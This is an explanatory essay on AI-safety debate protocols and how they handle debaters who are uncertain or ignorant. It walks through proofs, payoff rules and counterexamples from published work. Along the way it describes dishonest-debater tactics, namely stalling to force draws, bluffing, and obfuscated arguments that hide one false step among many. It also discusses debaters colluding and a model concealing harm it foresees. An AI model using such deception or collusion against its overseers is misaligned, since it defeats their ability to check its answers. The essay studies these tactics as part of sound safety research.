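Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, put the burden of proof on definite answers in a discussion of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by fellow researcher Abram Demski. Demski had asked what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose it was fish, but no surviving evidence could show this. Shah replied that an honest debater would say that current information can't settle the question, or that the best possible answer is a guess based on the usual ancient Greek diet. If the opponent objects, the honest debater challenges it to give a better answer, and it fails. Assuming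 both debaters play as well as possible, that failure is evidence that no better answer exists. Demski's own rules led to a similar result. If a player answers "fish" without giving an argument, the opponent can score by pointing that out, even though the answer is true.

Challenging the opponent to do better can mislead the judge if the opponent knows the answer but cannot show it. In another version of Kovařík and Carey's switch question, the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be on or off, so even one hidden switch leaves her at 50%. The payoff favours the debater whose answer is closer to her final probability. If neither debater has enough turns to reveal every switch alone, either one can keep her at 50% by revealing irrelevant facts. A debater who truthfully answers that the number is certainly odd then loses half a point to one who answers 50%. Kovařík and Carey prove that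 50% is the only optimal answer even though both debaters know the truth, so the judge cannot distinguish this debate from one about a coin that nobody has seen.

Requiring proof of definite answers can also favour the side that needs less evidence. Suppose a user asks whether one person wrote all twenty letters in a collection. A debater who truthfully says yes must support the claim for every letter, while the opponent only has to avoid helping to prove it. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because the false answer can win whenever the debate is too short to present the full case for the true one.

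### Letting the judge declare a draw

The judge could also declare a draw. If the game is zero-sum and treats both debaters alike, each then scores 0. A win scores +1 and a loss −1, so a debater that would win with probability w if the judge reached a decision has an expected score of 2w − 1. If it can confuse the judge into declaring a draw, it scores 0 instead.

A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has an expected score of −0.8, so it gains 0.8 by forcing a draw, and its honest opponent loses the same amount. The incentive is even stronger with the medieval texts. If a careful judge would always rule for the likelier side, the rival who argues for different authors will lose every time, so he gains a full point by making the evidence look inconclusive.

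Barnes and colleagues list delay and confusion among the ways a dishonest debater might force a draw. Kovařík and Carey show how stalling could work. The dishonest debater reveals a fact that seems to refute the honest case, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing another fact that answers it. In a worse version, each objection takes several turns to answer. The judge eventually runs out of patience and goes with her first impression, which may be wrong. If she can declare a draw, she avoids that mistake, but the dishonest debater doesn't lose.

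Shah had a different reason for wanting to let the judge say "I don't know". Demski had argued that a judge who hears only the opening answers will reward the most convincing one, true or not. Shah replied that this happens because the judge has to choose. If she could say "I don't know", and the debaters then received nothing or split the reward, a debater would have to give her an answer she could verify.

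Demski answered that the judge may not notice that she doesn't know. Suppose a debater proposes a route for a travelling salesman. The judge could check its length by adding up the distances, but she approves any route the debater calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without doing the sum. She would never say "I don't know" about such a route. An undecided verdict helps only if the judge can tell that she hasn't seen enough evidence.

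### Making both debaters pay for confusion

Penalizing both debaters for an inconclusive debate would remove the reward for stalling. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes Vojtěch Kovařík's argument against doing this. In his example, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would improve the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

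Suppose a win scores +1, a loss scores −1, and the debate is otherwise even, so a debater who stays quiet expects 0. If it points out the flaw, the judge reaches a decision 90% of the time, and the debater wins 55% of those decisions. It therefore wins 49.5% of the time, loses 40.5%, and leaves the judge confused the other 10%. If confusion counts as a draw, the debater expects +0.09 and should speak up. If confusion costs both debaters a point, the game is no longer zero-sum and the debater expects −0.01, so it should keep quiet, and the judge never hears about the flaw.

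The penalty also discourages debaters from admitting that nobody knows the answer. In that case the debate should end undecided, but both debaters would then lose a point. They would do better to lead the judge to a decision she feels sure of, even if the evidence doesn't support it.

Demski nevertheless proposed a game that isn't zero-sum, because he wanted a debater with nothing honest left to say to stop. Under a win-or-lose verdict, conceding means a certain loss, while a false reply might win if the debate ends before the opponent can answer. His game scores each turn separately:

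- A reply that seems to defeat the previous argument earns +1.
- The debater whose argument it defeats loses 2.
- Conceding or saying something unconvincing earns 0.

In his example, someone asks two AI systems what to do with $100 they found. The first suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for colleagues instead. The judge agrees with the second AI, which scores +1 while the first scores −2. The first then replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. This time the judge agrees with the first AI, the second concedes, and both finish with −1.

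The larger penalty is meant to make bluffing unprofitable. Suppose there is a probability p that the debate ends right after a false reply, a probability r that the opponent refutes the reply if it continues, and a penalty L for being refuted. Ignoring later turns, the false reply is worth

1 − (1 − p) × r × L.

If p is 10% and the opponent always finds the refutation, the reply is worth +0.1 when the penalty is 1, so a debater should always bluff. When the penalty is 2, the reply is worth −0.8, so the debater should concede, which carries no further penalty.

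Shah pointed out that the same penalty can deter an honest second debater from objecting. If the opening answer is false, the second debater earns 1 for refuting it but loses 2 if the first debater then convinces the judge with a false rebuttal. With the same 10% chance of the debate ending, the second debater does better on average by staying quiet if a false rebuttal would work more than 56% of the time. The first debater can then lie unchallenged. Demski agreed that this was "really bad".

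He also conceded that honesty can be an equilibrium in a zero-sum game that scores a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Both debaters give the true answer, neither attacks it, and they draw. But he called this equilibrium extremely weak because a debater might lose nothing on average by attacking the true answer. If each side can always find another convincing reply, the winner would be whoever happened to speak last, so the attacker would average 0, the same score as for agreeing. Shah replied that this problem disappears if some honest arguments have no convincing false rebuttal and the debate is long enough to reach them.

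Shah argued that if every argument has a convincing rebuttal, no way of scoring the judge's opinions can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. Demski accepted this and added a note to his essay saying that he had not given much of an argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring. He still thought that lies might be harder to find during training, even if they always exist. But he noted that a dishonest debater would then already struggle to keep arguing forever, so there would be little need for the larger penalty.

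### Rewarding both debaters for admitting ignorance

A shared reward for agreeing that nobody knows would encourage collusion. Two evenly matched debaters average 0 when they compete, so any positive reward would make agreeing more attractive to both than debating. A shared penalty would push both towards definite answers. A reward of exactly 0 avoids both problems but gives a debater no reason to prefer admitting ignorance to an even chance of winning with a bold claim.

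Irving and colleagues' objection to rewarding both debaters for honesty also applies to admissions of ignorance, because nobody can check in advance whether such an admission is honest. Kovařík and Carey expect debaters to strike the bargain "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me" if both gain when both answers look good, or if both lose when the debate is inconclusive.

Zero-sum payoffs also offer some protection against collusion when debaters remember earlier debates. Irving and colleagues argue that memory doesn't change optimal play in zero-sum debate, because a debater does at least as well by treating each debate separately. With shared payoffs, debaters could learn over many debates to avoid lowering each other's scores. Demski's scoring has this weakness if the judge accepts false rebuttals, because each debater can then gain 1 point by making the other lose 2, and both score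 higher if neither does this.

Demski thought that people who fear collusion treat the training process too much like a person. If training rewards each statement only for its immediate result, a debater should learn to win the point rather than cooperate with its opponent. But he acknowledged that a system might develop its own goals during training and collude to pursue them, which would need a separate remedy.

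### Which kinds of ignorance a debater can defend

A debater can best defend a claim of ignorance when its opponent could easily disprove it if it were false. If one debater says that neither of them can factor RSA-2048, an opponent who can factor it only has to print the two factors, and the judge can multiply them to check. If the opponent prints nothing, the judge has good reason to believe the claim. The 100-move game works the same way. Plato's lunch is a slightly weaker case. A letter describing the meal would settle the question, but if the opponent doesn't produce one, the judge has to trust that it searched well enough to find one.

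A debater can't defend a claim of ignorance in this way if its opponent could know the answer without being able to show it. If the opponent has seen how a coin landed, but the coin will never be revealed to anyone else, its failure to prove "heads" is no evidence that it doesn't know. Shah gave two definitions of the answer that debate should produce: what people would want the AI to say if they knew everything it knows, and what people could justifiably believe after long reflection. He noted that the two differ when an AI knows something it can't justify to people. In that case, "nobody can tell" would be right only by the second definition.

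The expert on the medieval texts can defend some of her uncertainty. She can say that no known document names the author, because her rival could refute this by producing one. But she can't show that 70% is a better estimate than 95%, because no document contradicts either number. A judge who demands proof of certainty may prefer "nobody can be certain" to "certainly the same author", but would do so just as readily if the evidence supported 51% or 95%.

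## What the proofs that honesty wins assume the debaters know

The main proofs that honesty wins in debate assume that the debaters know the answer or can work it out, so they hardly deal with ignorance. They differ in how much an honest debater must know and in what happens if it knows less.

### Counting primes with unlimited computing power

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper covers a class of questions called PSPACE, which a computer can settle with limited memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below a very large number. A computer can test the numbers one by one and remember only the running total, but it will never finish if the limit has hundreds of digits. The judge can't count the primes either, but she can check whether any single number is prime.

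Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16. There are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice splits the range in half and states how many primes each half contains. The judge checks that her two counts add up to seven.
2. Since seven is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until only one number is left.
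4. The judge checks whether that number is prime.

In the table, Alice gives the correct count for every half that Bob doesn't pick.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 only | 1 | 0 |

The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If she had said six at the start, she could have given the true count at every split, and Bob would have had no false count to expose. Four splits narrow a range of 16 numbers to one, and 30 splits do the same for a range of about a billion.

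The same method works for other long computations. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, Bob says which half of the computation contains an error, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. A computer with 100 bits of memory can run for about 10³⁰ steps without repeating itself, but the debate needs only about 100 splits. To prove the general theorem, Irving and colleagues use a textbook result that every PSPACE question can be turned into a game of alternating moves that the judge can score quickly at the end. Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is yes, so optimal play gives the right answer.

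To play optimally, Alice has to know the exact count for every half, and Bob has to know which of her counts is wrong. The theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power, so they always know. If Bob can't count the primes, he has to guess. Alice can confine her error to one number in a billion, and he would then find it in about one debate in a billion. In the rest, he ends up challenging a correct count and loses, even though he was right that her total was wrong.

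The theorem also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake in the final check. Suppose she wrongly believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13). Alice can then overstate the number of primes by one and count 91 as the extra prime. If Bob correctly picks the half with the wrong count each time, he leads the judge to 91, and she rules for Alice. Being right about almost every number is therefore not enough, because the debaters determine which number the judge checks. Irving and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and present the theorem as an analogy for debates with human judges.

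A debater with enough computing power can always find the number of primes, because arithmetic determines it. But no amount of computing power would let a debater work out how Irving and colleagues' hidden coin landed, or who wrote the two medieval texts, even by comparing every word in them.

The theorem can still cover a probability if a formal model defines it. Suppose scholars agree on a statistical model with a vast list of equally likely histories that fit the evidence. The share of histories in which one person wrote both texts can then be found by counting. If that share is 70%, an expert who says 70% can defeat a rival who says 99% by repeatedly splitting the list. But she has to be able to compute the share exactly, and everyone has to accept the model, because debaters who disagree about which model to use have no common list to split.

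### Debaters who see all the evidence

Kovařík and Carey analyse a model in which the world is a long list of features, such as the pixels of an image. The debaters see every feature, but the judge sees only the ones they reveal. Each debater opens with a number between 0 and 1, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, up to N each. The judge knows in advance how likely each combination of features is, and updates her estimate correctly. A debater's payoff is the distance between its opponent's number and the judge's final estimate, minus the distance between its own number and that estimate.

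The truthful answer wins if it depends on no more than N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone, and the judge reaches the truth whatever the opponent does. With one more relevant feature, the truthful answer is no longer guaranteed to win, and the winning answer can be as wrong as possible. One of Kovařík and Carey's counterexamples is the question about hidden switches, where an answer of 50% beat one that both debaters knew to be true.

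Kovařík and Carey also analyse a special case that resembles the debate about the medieval texts. The question is how likely a hidden fact is, given all the features. The debaters see every feature but not the fact itself, so the correct answer is a probability. Each feature is independent evidence for or against the fact. They prove that the only optimal answer is the probability the judge will reach once each side has shown its N strongest pieces of evidence.

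For example, suppose the judge starts at even odds on whether one person wrote both texts, and there are three pieces of evidence. A shared rare word is 4 times as likely if one person wrote both, and a shared source is 3.5 times as likely. A difference in dialect is 6 times as likely if different people wrote them. Together they give odds of (4 × 3.5) to 6, or 7 to 3, which is a 70% probability that one person wrote both.

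- If each debater can show two pieces of evidence, the judge sees all three and reaches 70%. The expert should say 70%.
- If each can show only one, the judge sees the rare word and the dialect. The odds are then 4 to 6, so she reaches 40%. An expert who says 70% loses 0.3 points to a rival who says 40%.

In a long enough debate, calibrated hedging is the only optimal strategy, even though nobody can check who wrote the texts. This result holds only if the judge weighs evidence as well as the debaters do and the debaters know in advance everything that either side could show.

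Kovařík and Carey leave the case of debaters with partial information to later work, and their payoff could reward such debaters for overclaiming. Suppose the expert suspects that her rival has found new evidence against a single author. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the judge will end at 90% and a 40% chance that the judge will end at 20%, so her average credence is 62%. If she says 62%, her average distance from the judge's final estimate is 0.34, but if she says 90%, it is only 0.28, so she does better to say 90%. If the payoff used squared distances instead, her best answer would be 62%.

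### Writing out the whole argument

A proof that gives the honest debater unlimited computing power may be useless for training real systems. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) set out to remove that assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In a 2024 version of the paper, they explain that earlier theory allowed debate rules under which an honest model could win only by searching through every possible solution. Under their own rules, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it would take to solve the problem without a debate, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

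Their example is an AI system that drafts a legal contract too long for anyone to check in full. In one of their simpler protocols, one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other names a step it considers wrong, and a person checks only that step. If the reasoning contains an error, an honest opponent finds it by going through the steps itself. If there is no error, any accusation fails. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the contract is.

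The honest debater must be able to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. The true answer is whatever a written procedure produces when people supply the judgments it calls for, such as whether a clause is ambiguous. Both debaters must also predict those judgments very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption may overestimate AI systems' abilities. They add that very powerful systems may reach conclusions by computations that nobody could write out at a manageable length.

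People often disagree about such judgments, so the paper's main theorem treats each one as partly random. Randomness was a problem for the 2018 method of splitting a computation in half. Irving and colleagues pointed out that a dishonest debater could choose the random events so that every step looked plausible but the final outcome was extremely unlikely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having one debater state a probability for each uncertain step and then having both debaters jointly generate a random number that decides what happens, so neither can steer it. The opponent can challenge any stated probability, and a group of human raters settles the challenge.

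For example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and wants to exclude studies with clear flaws in their methods. One debater excludes a study and states a 75% chance that a person would call it clearly flawed. If the other debater objects, human raters judge the study, and the first debater wins only if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%. If that share is about 75%, a debater that had said 99% would lose, so the rule penalizes overclaiming. But like a scored margin that uses the judge's ruling, it rewards forecasting people's opinions. A debater that is certain the study is sound should still say 75% if it expects three quarters of the raters to call it clearly flawed.

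The theorem allows very little error in these forecasts, because small errors can add up over a long argument. It assumes that if every human judgment became one percentage point more or less likely, the probability of a final "yes" would change by at most K points. Even when K is 1, the protocol as written rejects a stated probability that is off by a sixth of a percentage point. Checking that takes about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The number of ratings does not grow with the length of the argument, which is what matters for the theory. But because it is so large, the theorem does not describe a practical test of whether a debater should have said 75% or 80%.

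The answer to the whole question is still yes or no. The theorem covers procedures that end in "yes" more than two thirds of the time when the true answer is yes, and less than one third when it is no. Suppose that 70% of expert panels following an agreed procedure would conclude that one person wrote both medieval texts. Under the theorem, "same author" then counts as the true answer and the debater who argues for it counts as honest, so the verdict leaves out the 70% figure. If only 60% of panels would reach that conclusion, the theorem gives neither debater a guarantee. To keep the probability, the user would have to ask about it directly, for example whether the procedure puts the chance of a single author between 65% and 75%.

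This theorem is little help to a debater that doesn't know the answer. When the AI has to propose its own solution, the proof assumes that the honest debater already has one and an argument that people could check. If a good solution exists but the debater hasn't found it, its opponent can refute whatever it offers instead, so "no" wins even though the true answer is yes.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which "may not be realistic". They prove that a single system can sometimes demonstrate its result without an opponent. One of their methods works if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments, say 1%, were wrong. To change such a result, a system would have to falsify more than 1% of the judgments, and a person who checked 500 at random would miss all the false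 ones less than 1% of the time. The full method also has to stop the system from changing its answers between checks.

A case for common authorship might be robust in this way if it is built from hundreds of small clues, but not if it depends on one unusual dialect form. Even without an opponent, the system that Chen and colleagues describe still needs knowledge, because it has to carry out the whole computation to have anything to demonstrate.

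### Puzzles that the debaters already understood

In OpenAI's 2019 experiments with human debaters, Barnes and colleagues also favoured physics puzzles that the debaters understood deeply and felt confident about, but that still confused judges. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They avoided questions whose answers nobody could explain, such as the one about slinkies, and said they did not expect or require debate to work in such cases.

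Choosing such questions was a sensible way to find flaws in the method. If judges reached the wrong answer even though the debaters knew the right one, the problem was probably in the debate rules. But good results on these puzzles would be weak evidence about debaters who are only 70% sure, because the experimenters had left out the questions that would leave debaters that uncertain.

The judges also received instructions that suited debaters who knew the answer. Barnes and colleagues told them that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and make true claims, and to assume that this debater never lied or misled. A debater should therefore lose if the judge found compelling evidence that it had been misleading. If both debaters agreed on a claim, the judge could take it as true. These assumptions simplified the judge's task, because detecting a lie is often easier than weighing two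 complicated arguments.

Barnes and colleagues argued that the instruction was harmless even though both debaters might lie in training. If a judge who follows it prefers honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best way to play, regardless of how she would judge two liars. But they warned that if judges reliably reward only complete honesty, a model that lies a little less than before may gain nothing during training, so it may never learn to be honest.

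The instruction causes a different problem when both debaters are honest and neither knows the answer. It is about honesty, but a judge who follows it can easily treat it as a promise that the honest debater is right. If two experts with 70% credence both say "same author", the judge will take that as established, despite a 30% chance that they are wrong. If they disagree about a detail and one turns out to be mistaken, the judge may conclude that the mistaken one is the liar.

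### When both debaters can only say that something is wrong

Even a debater who knows the right answer may not know what is wrong with an argument against it. In one of the 2019 debates, Beth Barnes argued both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used the Bernoulli principle, that pressure is lower where water flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

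This is an obfuscated argument, and Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, the number that nobody can factor. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. Mathematicians have fast tests that can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The honest debater therefore reports that such a test shows that RSA-2048 has factors, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

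- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- It has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but not which. If it could always tell which, it could factor RSA-2048, because each correct choice would halve the range that contains the smaller factor, and about a thousand correct choices would find it. The honest debater can only argue that its own proof is right, so one of the claims must be wrong. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest proof must be wrong, but that it doesn't know which one.

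Suppose the judge asks both debaters to break their arguments into ever smaller steps and then checks a few. Every step she checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step she checks in the dishonest one. To tell them apart reliably, she would have to check so many steps that the debate would save her little work.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Checking a proof that a test works is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so a judge could reasonably expect the dishonest debater to find an error in the proof if there were one. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and those arguments looked much more like honest ones. An honest debater that has solved many similar problems might sense that its opponent's approach is suspicious, but it may have no way to convey this to the judge.

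Their recipe for such arguments requires no special knowledge. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses another claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, which produces four assertions, only one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, still with only one false, and checking one at random would find the false one about 0.1% of the time.

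Debaters with limited computing power face the same problem when they count primes. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly over short ranges but only estimate over long ones. Suppose the dishonest debater overstates the number of primes among a billion numbers by 1,000 and spreads the excess evenly. The honest debater can't tell which half is worse, so it picks one at random, and that half contains about half of the errors. After ten splits, about one error is left and twenty splits remain, so the debate will almost certainly end at a number the dishonest debater described correctly.

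Barnes and Christiano conclude that people should trust a debate's result only if its argument is short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues meet a version of this condition by requiring the honest debater to go through the whole written argument, and they leave obfuscated arguments too long for this as an open problem. A later design, prover-estimator debate, is meant to let the honest side respond with probabilities instead of having to locate the flaw.

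The condition excludes a lot of justified confidence. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even though they couldn't write out, in reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step. The medieval expert's 70% may come from having read thousands of texts, and she may not be able to list the comparisons that led her to 70% rather than 60%.

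### Does debate only promise what a model knows?

A defender of debate can reply that none of these proofs was meant to show that debate helps with questions nobody can answer. Barnes and Christiano describe their goal as learning "anything that a machine learning model knows". If a model can efficiently find the right answer, debate should favour that answer. If no one knows who wrote two medieval texts, neither debate nor any other training method can be expected to reveal it.

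The reply is particularly strong as an argument about safety. Barnes and Christiano are mainly concerned with a model that recommends a plan and conceals the harm it knows the plan will cause. A model that doesn't foresee the harm can't be concealing it. Training can also give both debaters the same knowledge, because they can be copies of one model. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activity, which they expect would make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

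However, a debater that doesn't know the answer still knows how strongly the evidence supports it. The expert can't name the author, but she knows that the evidence favours a single author by about 7 to 3. If debate rewards her for saying 99%, it fails to elicit something she knows. This could be serious in the cases that concern Barnes and Christiano, since supervisors would want to know if a model gives its own plan a 30% chance of disaster. Barnes and Christiano seem to agree that debate should reveal such probabilities, because they added a proper scoring rule to their protocol so that debaters could state them. A copy of the expert debating against her would know that she believes 70%, but it would still have to convince the judge that 99% is too high.

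Obfuscated arguments also undermine the reply, because in those cases the honest debater knows the answer and can still fail to convince the judge. It knows, for example, that RSA-2048 has factors and that the other debater's conclusion is false. A defender could limit the promise to answers that a model can support with a manageable argument. Barnes and Christiano largely accept this limit. They distinguish knowledge from step-by-step reasoning, which debate is meant to verify, from knowledge of patterns in data, which they think may need other methods. Much of what language models know about texts and authors probably comes from patterns in data.

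Even this narrower promise is hard to use if nobody can tell from outside whether the model knows the answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions it gets, and debate training ensures that it states those correctly. It guesses on the other 20% with equal confidence and is right half the time, so 90% of its answers are right. If people start asking harder questions and the model knows only 30% of the answers, its accuracy falls to 65%, but it states its answers just as confidently. The promise holds in both cases, but users can't tell which answers it covers. They could measure the drop in accuracy on checkable questions, but they would never notice it on questions like the one about the medieval texts.

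Running a debate for each question might not reveal the difference. In the scheme that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, people give no feedback after training, and users trust the first debater's answer unless the second points out a flaw. In the theorem, an honest second debater can find any flaw, so its silence is good evidence that there is none. If neither debater knows the answer, the second may be silent because it has no better answer.

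The defender therefore needs a separate way to tell whether the model knows the answer. Developers could ask it the same question many times and see whether its answer changes, but a model can give the same wrong guess every time. They could also ask how sure it is, but it needs an incentive to answer truthfully. In Kovařík and Carey's model, debaters have that incentive if they can show all the evidence to a judge who weighs it correctly. Theorem 1 provides no such incentive because its debaters are never unsure, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues reward only accurate forecasts of what human raters will say.

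## Protocols in which a debater can win without knowing the answer

An honest debater can know that an obfuscated argument contains a mistake and still lose because it can't say which step is wrong. Two newer protocols don't require it to identify that step. In prover-estimator debate, the honest debater can win by giving each step a reasonable probability. In a protocol that Li and colleagues published in 2026, it can win by picking steps at random for the judge to check.

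### Arguing and estimating as separate jobs

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. The *prover*, Alice, answers the question and argues for her answer. The *estimator*, Bob, only states probabilities.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims that would settle it.
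3. Bob states a probability for each sub-claim.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. After d rounds of splitting, Alice says once more whether Bob's latest probability is too low or too high, and a human judge decides whether the last sub-claim is true.

When debaters split up the count of primes, Bob had to choose which part to attack, so he needed to know where the mistake was. Here Alice has to say where Bob is mistaken and in which direction.

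Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Her payoff has three parts, and a number r between 0 and 1 makes the later rounds count for more:

- For her opening answer, she receives on average rᵈ⁺¹ times the probability Bob gave to that answer.
- For each round of splitting, she receives rᵏ × a × (m − p), where k counts down from d to 1.
- For the judge's ruling, she receives a × (v − p).

Here p is the probability Bob has already stated for the disputed claim, and m is the probability his new estimates imply for it. Alice's verdict on p is a, which is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The value of v is 1 if the judge accepts the last sub-claim and 0 if not.

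Suppose Alice says that at least two of three letters mention a plague. All three do, but the judge has time to read only one. There is one round of splitting, with one sub-claim for each letter, and r is ½. The table shows what Alice earns if she is honest.

| Bob's probabilities | Opening answer | Splitting | Judge's ruling | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the claim, 100% for each letter | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
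| 20% for the claim, 100% for each letter | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 20% for the claim, 29% for each letter | 0.05 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Bob loses least when he is honest. If he understates the claim but tells the truth about the letters, his numbers contradict each other. If he understates the letters too, his numbers are consistent, but the judge reads one of the letters and finds him wrong.

### Why reasonable doubt is enough

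Now suppose Alice lies. Her claim follows only if all fifty steps of an argument are true, but exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim 0% and each step 98%. These numbers are consistent, because an argument with one false step always fails, so Alice earns nothing for her opening answer or for the splitting. Whichever step she picks, saying that 98% is too low gains her 0.02 in 49 cases out of 50 and loses her 0.98 in the other, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Honestly answering no would have earned her 0.25.

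Under a win-or-lose verdict, a debater who honestly said 98% lost 98% of the time to one who said 99.99%. The new payoff depends on how far off Bob's number is, so a small doubt about a true step lowers his payoff only slightly.

The same rule rewards calibrated hedging whenever the debaters have the same evidence. If both think the judge will accept a sub-claim with probability c, and Bob states p, Alice picks the favourable direction and expects to gain the distance between c and p. Bob can reduce her expected gain to zero only by stating c. If c is 70%, Bob expects to lose 0.29 by saying 99% and 0.20 by giving an evasive 50%.

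This protocol does not always reward honesty, because Bob's best answer depends on what Alice believes. Suppose he thinks a sub-claim is 70% likely and knows that she thinks it is 90% likely. If he says 89%, she will call that too low and he expects to gain 0.19, whereas he expects to gain nothing by honestly saying 70%.

The proof therefore requires only that Bob's probabilities be *indistinguishable* from the truth to Alice, not that he know the truth. This means that if an answer to each sub-claim were drawn at random using his probabilities, no test Alice could carry out would, on average over many questions, tell the drawn answers from the real ones. For example, if she can't see any difference among a thousand sub-claims of which 700 are true, Bob can give each of them 70%.

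Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a Bob exists by describing how to build one. They start with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. If Alice could detect a discrepancy between these probabilities and the truth, they adjust the probabilities to shrink it, and repeat. The number of adjustments is limited, so Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice. However, the computing power he needs grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a round, so each round can have only a few.

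Nobody could carry out this procedure, because every adjustment compares Bob's numbers with true answers that would take an enormous computation to find. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training has to find it another way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

Alice could also know where the flaw is and hide it from Bob. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, raised this. Irving replied that the theory assumes debaters with the same abilities, such as two copies of one model, and that Bob should be able to read Alice's reasoning or her context. If Alice is a stronger model, she may win with arguments that Bob can't assess.

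### What an honest prover has to supply

Bob can also defeat a true claim by doubting each step a little. Suppose all fifty steps are true this time, but Bob gives the claim 0% and each step 98%. Alice says that 98% is too low, the judge agrees, and she gains 0.02. She would have gained 0.25 if Bob had honestly put the claim at 100%, so he does better by denying it.

To prevent this, Alice's argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small errors about the sub-claims can't add up to a large error about the claim. Write zᵢ for the true answer to sub-claim i (1 for true, 0 for false) and qᵢ for Bob's probability. Write z for the true answer to the claim and m for the probability his estimates imply. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

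|qᵢ − zᵢ| ≤ ε for all i implies |m − z| ≤ ρ × ε.

ρ is 1.5 for the three letters. It is 50 for the fifty steps, because an error of 0.02 in each step can produce an error of 1 in the claim.

The corrected proof in the July 2026 version of the paper uses this definition. The 2025 definition used *conditional* probabilities, such as the chance that the second letter mentions the plague given what the first one says. It required that if all of these were off by less than a fixed ε, the claim's probability would be off by less than ρ × ε, with ρ below 1. Errors would therefore shrink from the sub-claims to the claim.

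Such a condition doesn't cover errors that occur together. Bob could give an 80% chance that none of the letters mentions the plague and a 20% chance that all of them do. His overall probability is then off by 0.8 for both the claim and each letter, so the error hasn't shrunk at all. The corrected version compares overall probabilities and lets the error grow by a factor of ρ, which is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its sub-claims.

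The payoff rule then uses r = 1/ρ. Bob can make his error smaller by at most a factor of ρ each time Alice splits a claim, but the next round counts ρ times as much, so he gains nothing by postponing the moment when someone catches him. This gives two guarantees about Alice's payoff, V:

- *Completeness:* if Alice knows the answers to the claim and every sub-claim, and her argument is ρ-stable, she can ensure that E[V] ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, however powerful.
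- *Soundness:* for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power who can ensure that E[V] ≤ Pr[Alice is right]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where η is an error he can reduce with more computation.

In the soundness guarantee, E is the average over many questions, so an Alice who is right 80% of the time earns at most about 80% of what an Alice who is always honest and knowledgeable can ensure. Soundness doesn't require stability, but it also doesn't guarantee that the judge rules correctly in any particular debate.

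The reward for honesty can be small. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ is 1/256, while the judge's ruling can move the payoff by almost a full point in either direction. It would take many training debates to detect a reward that small.

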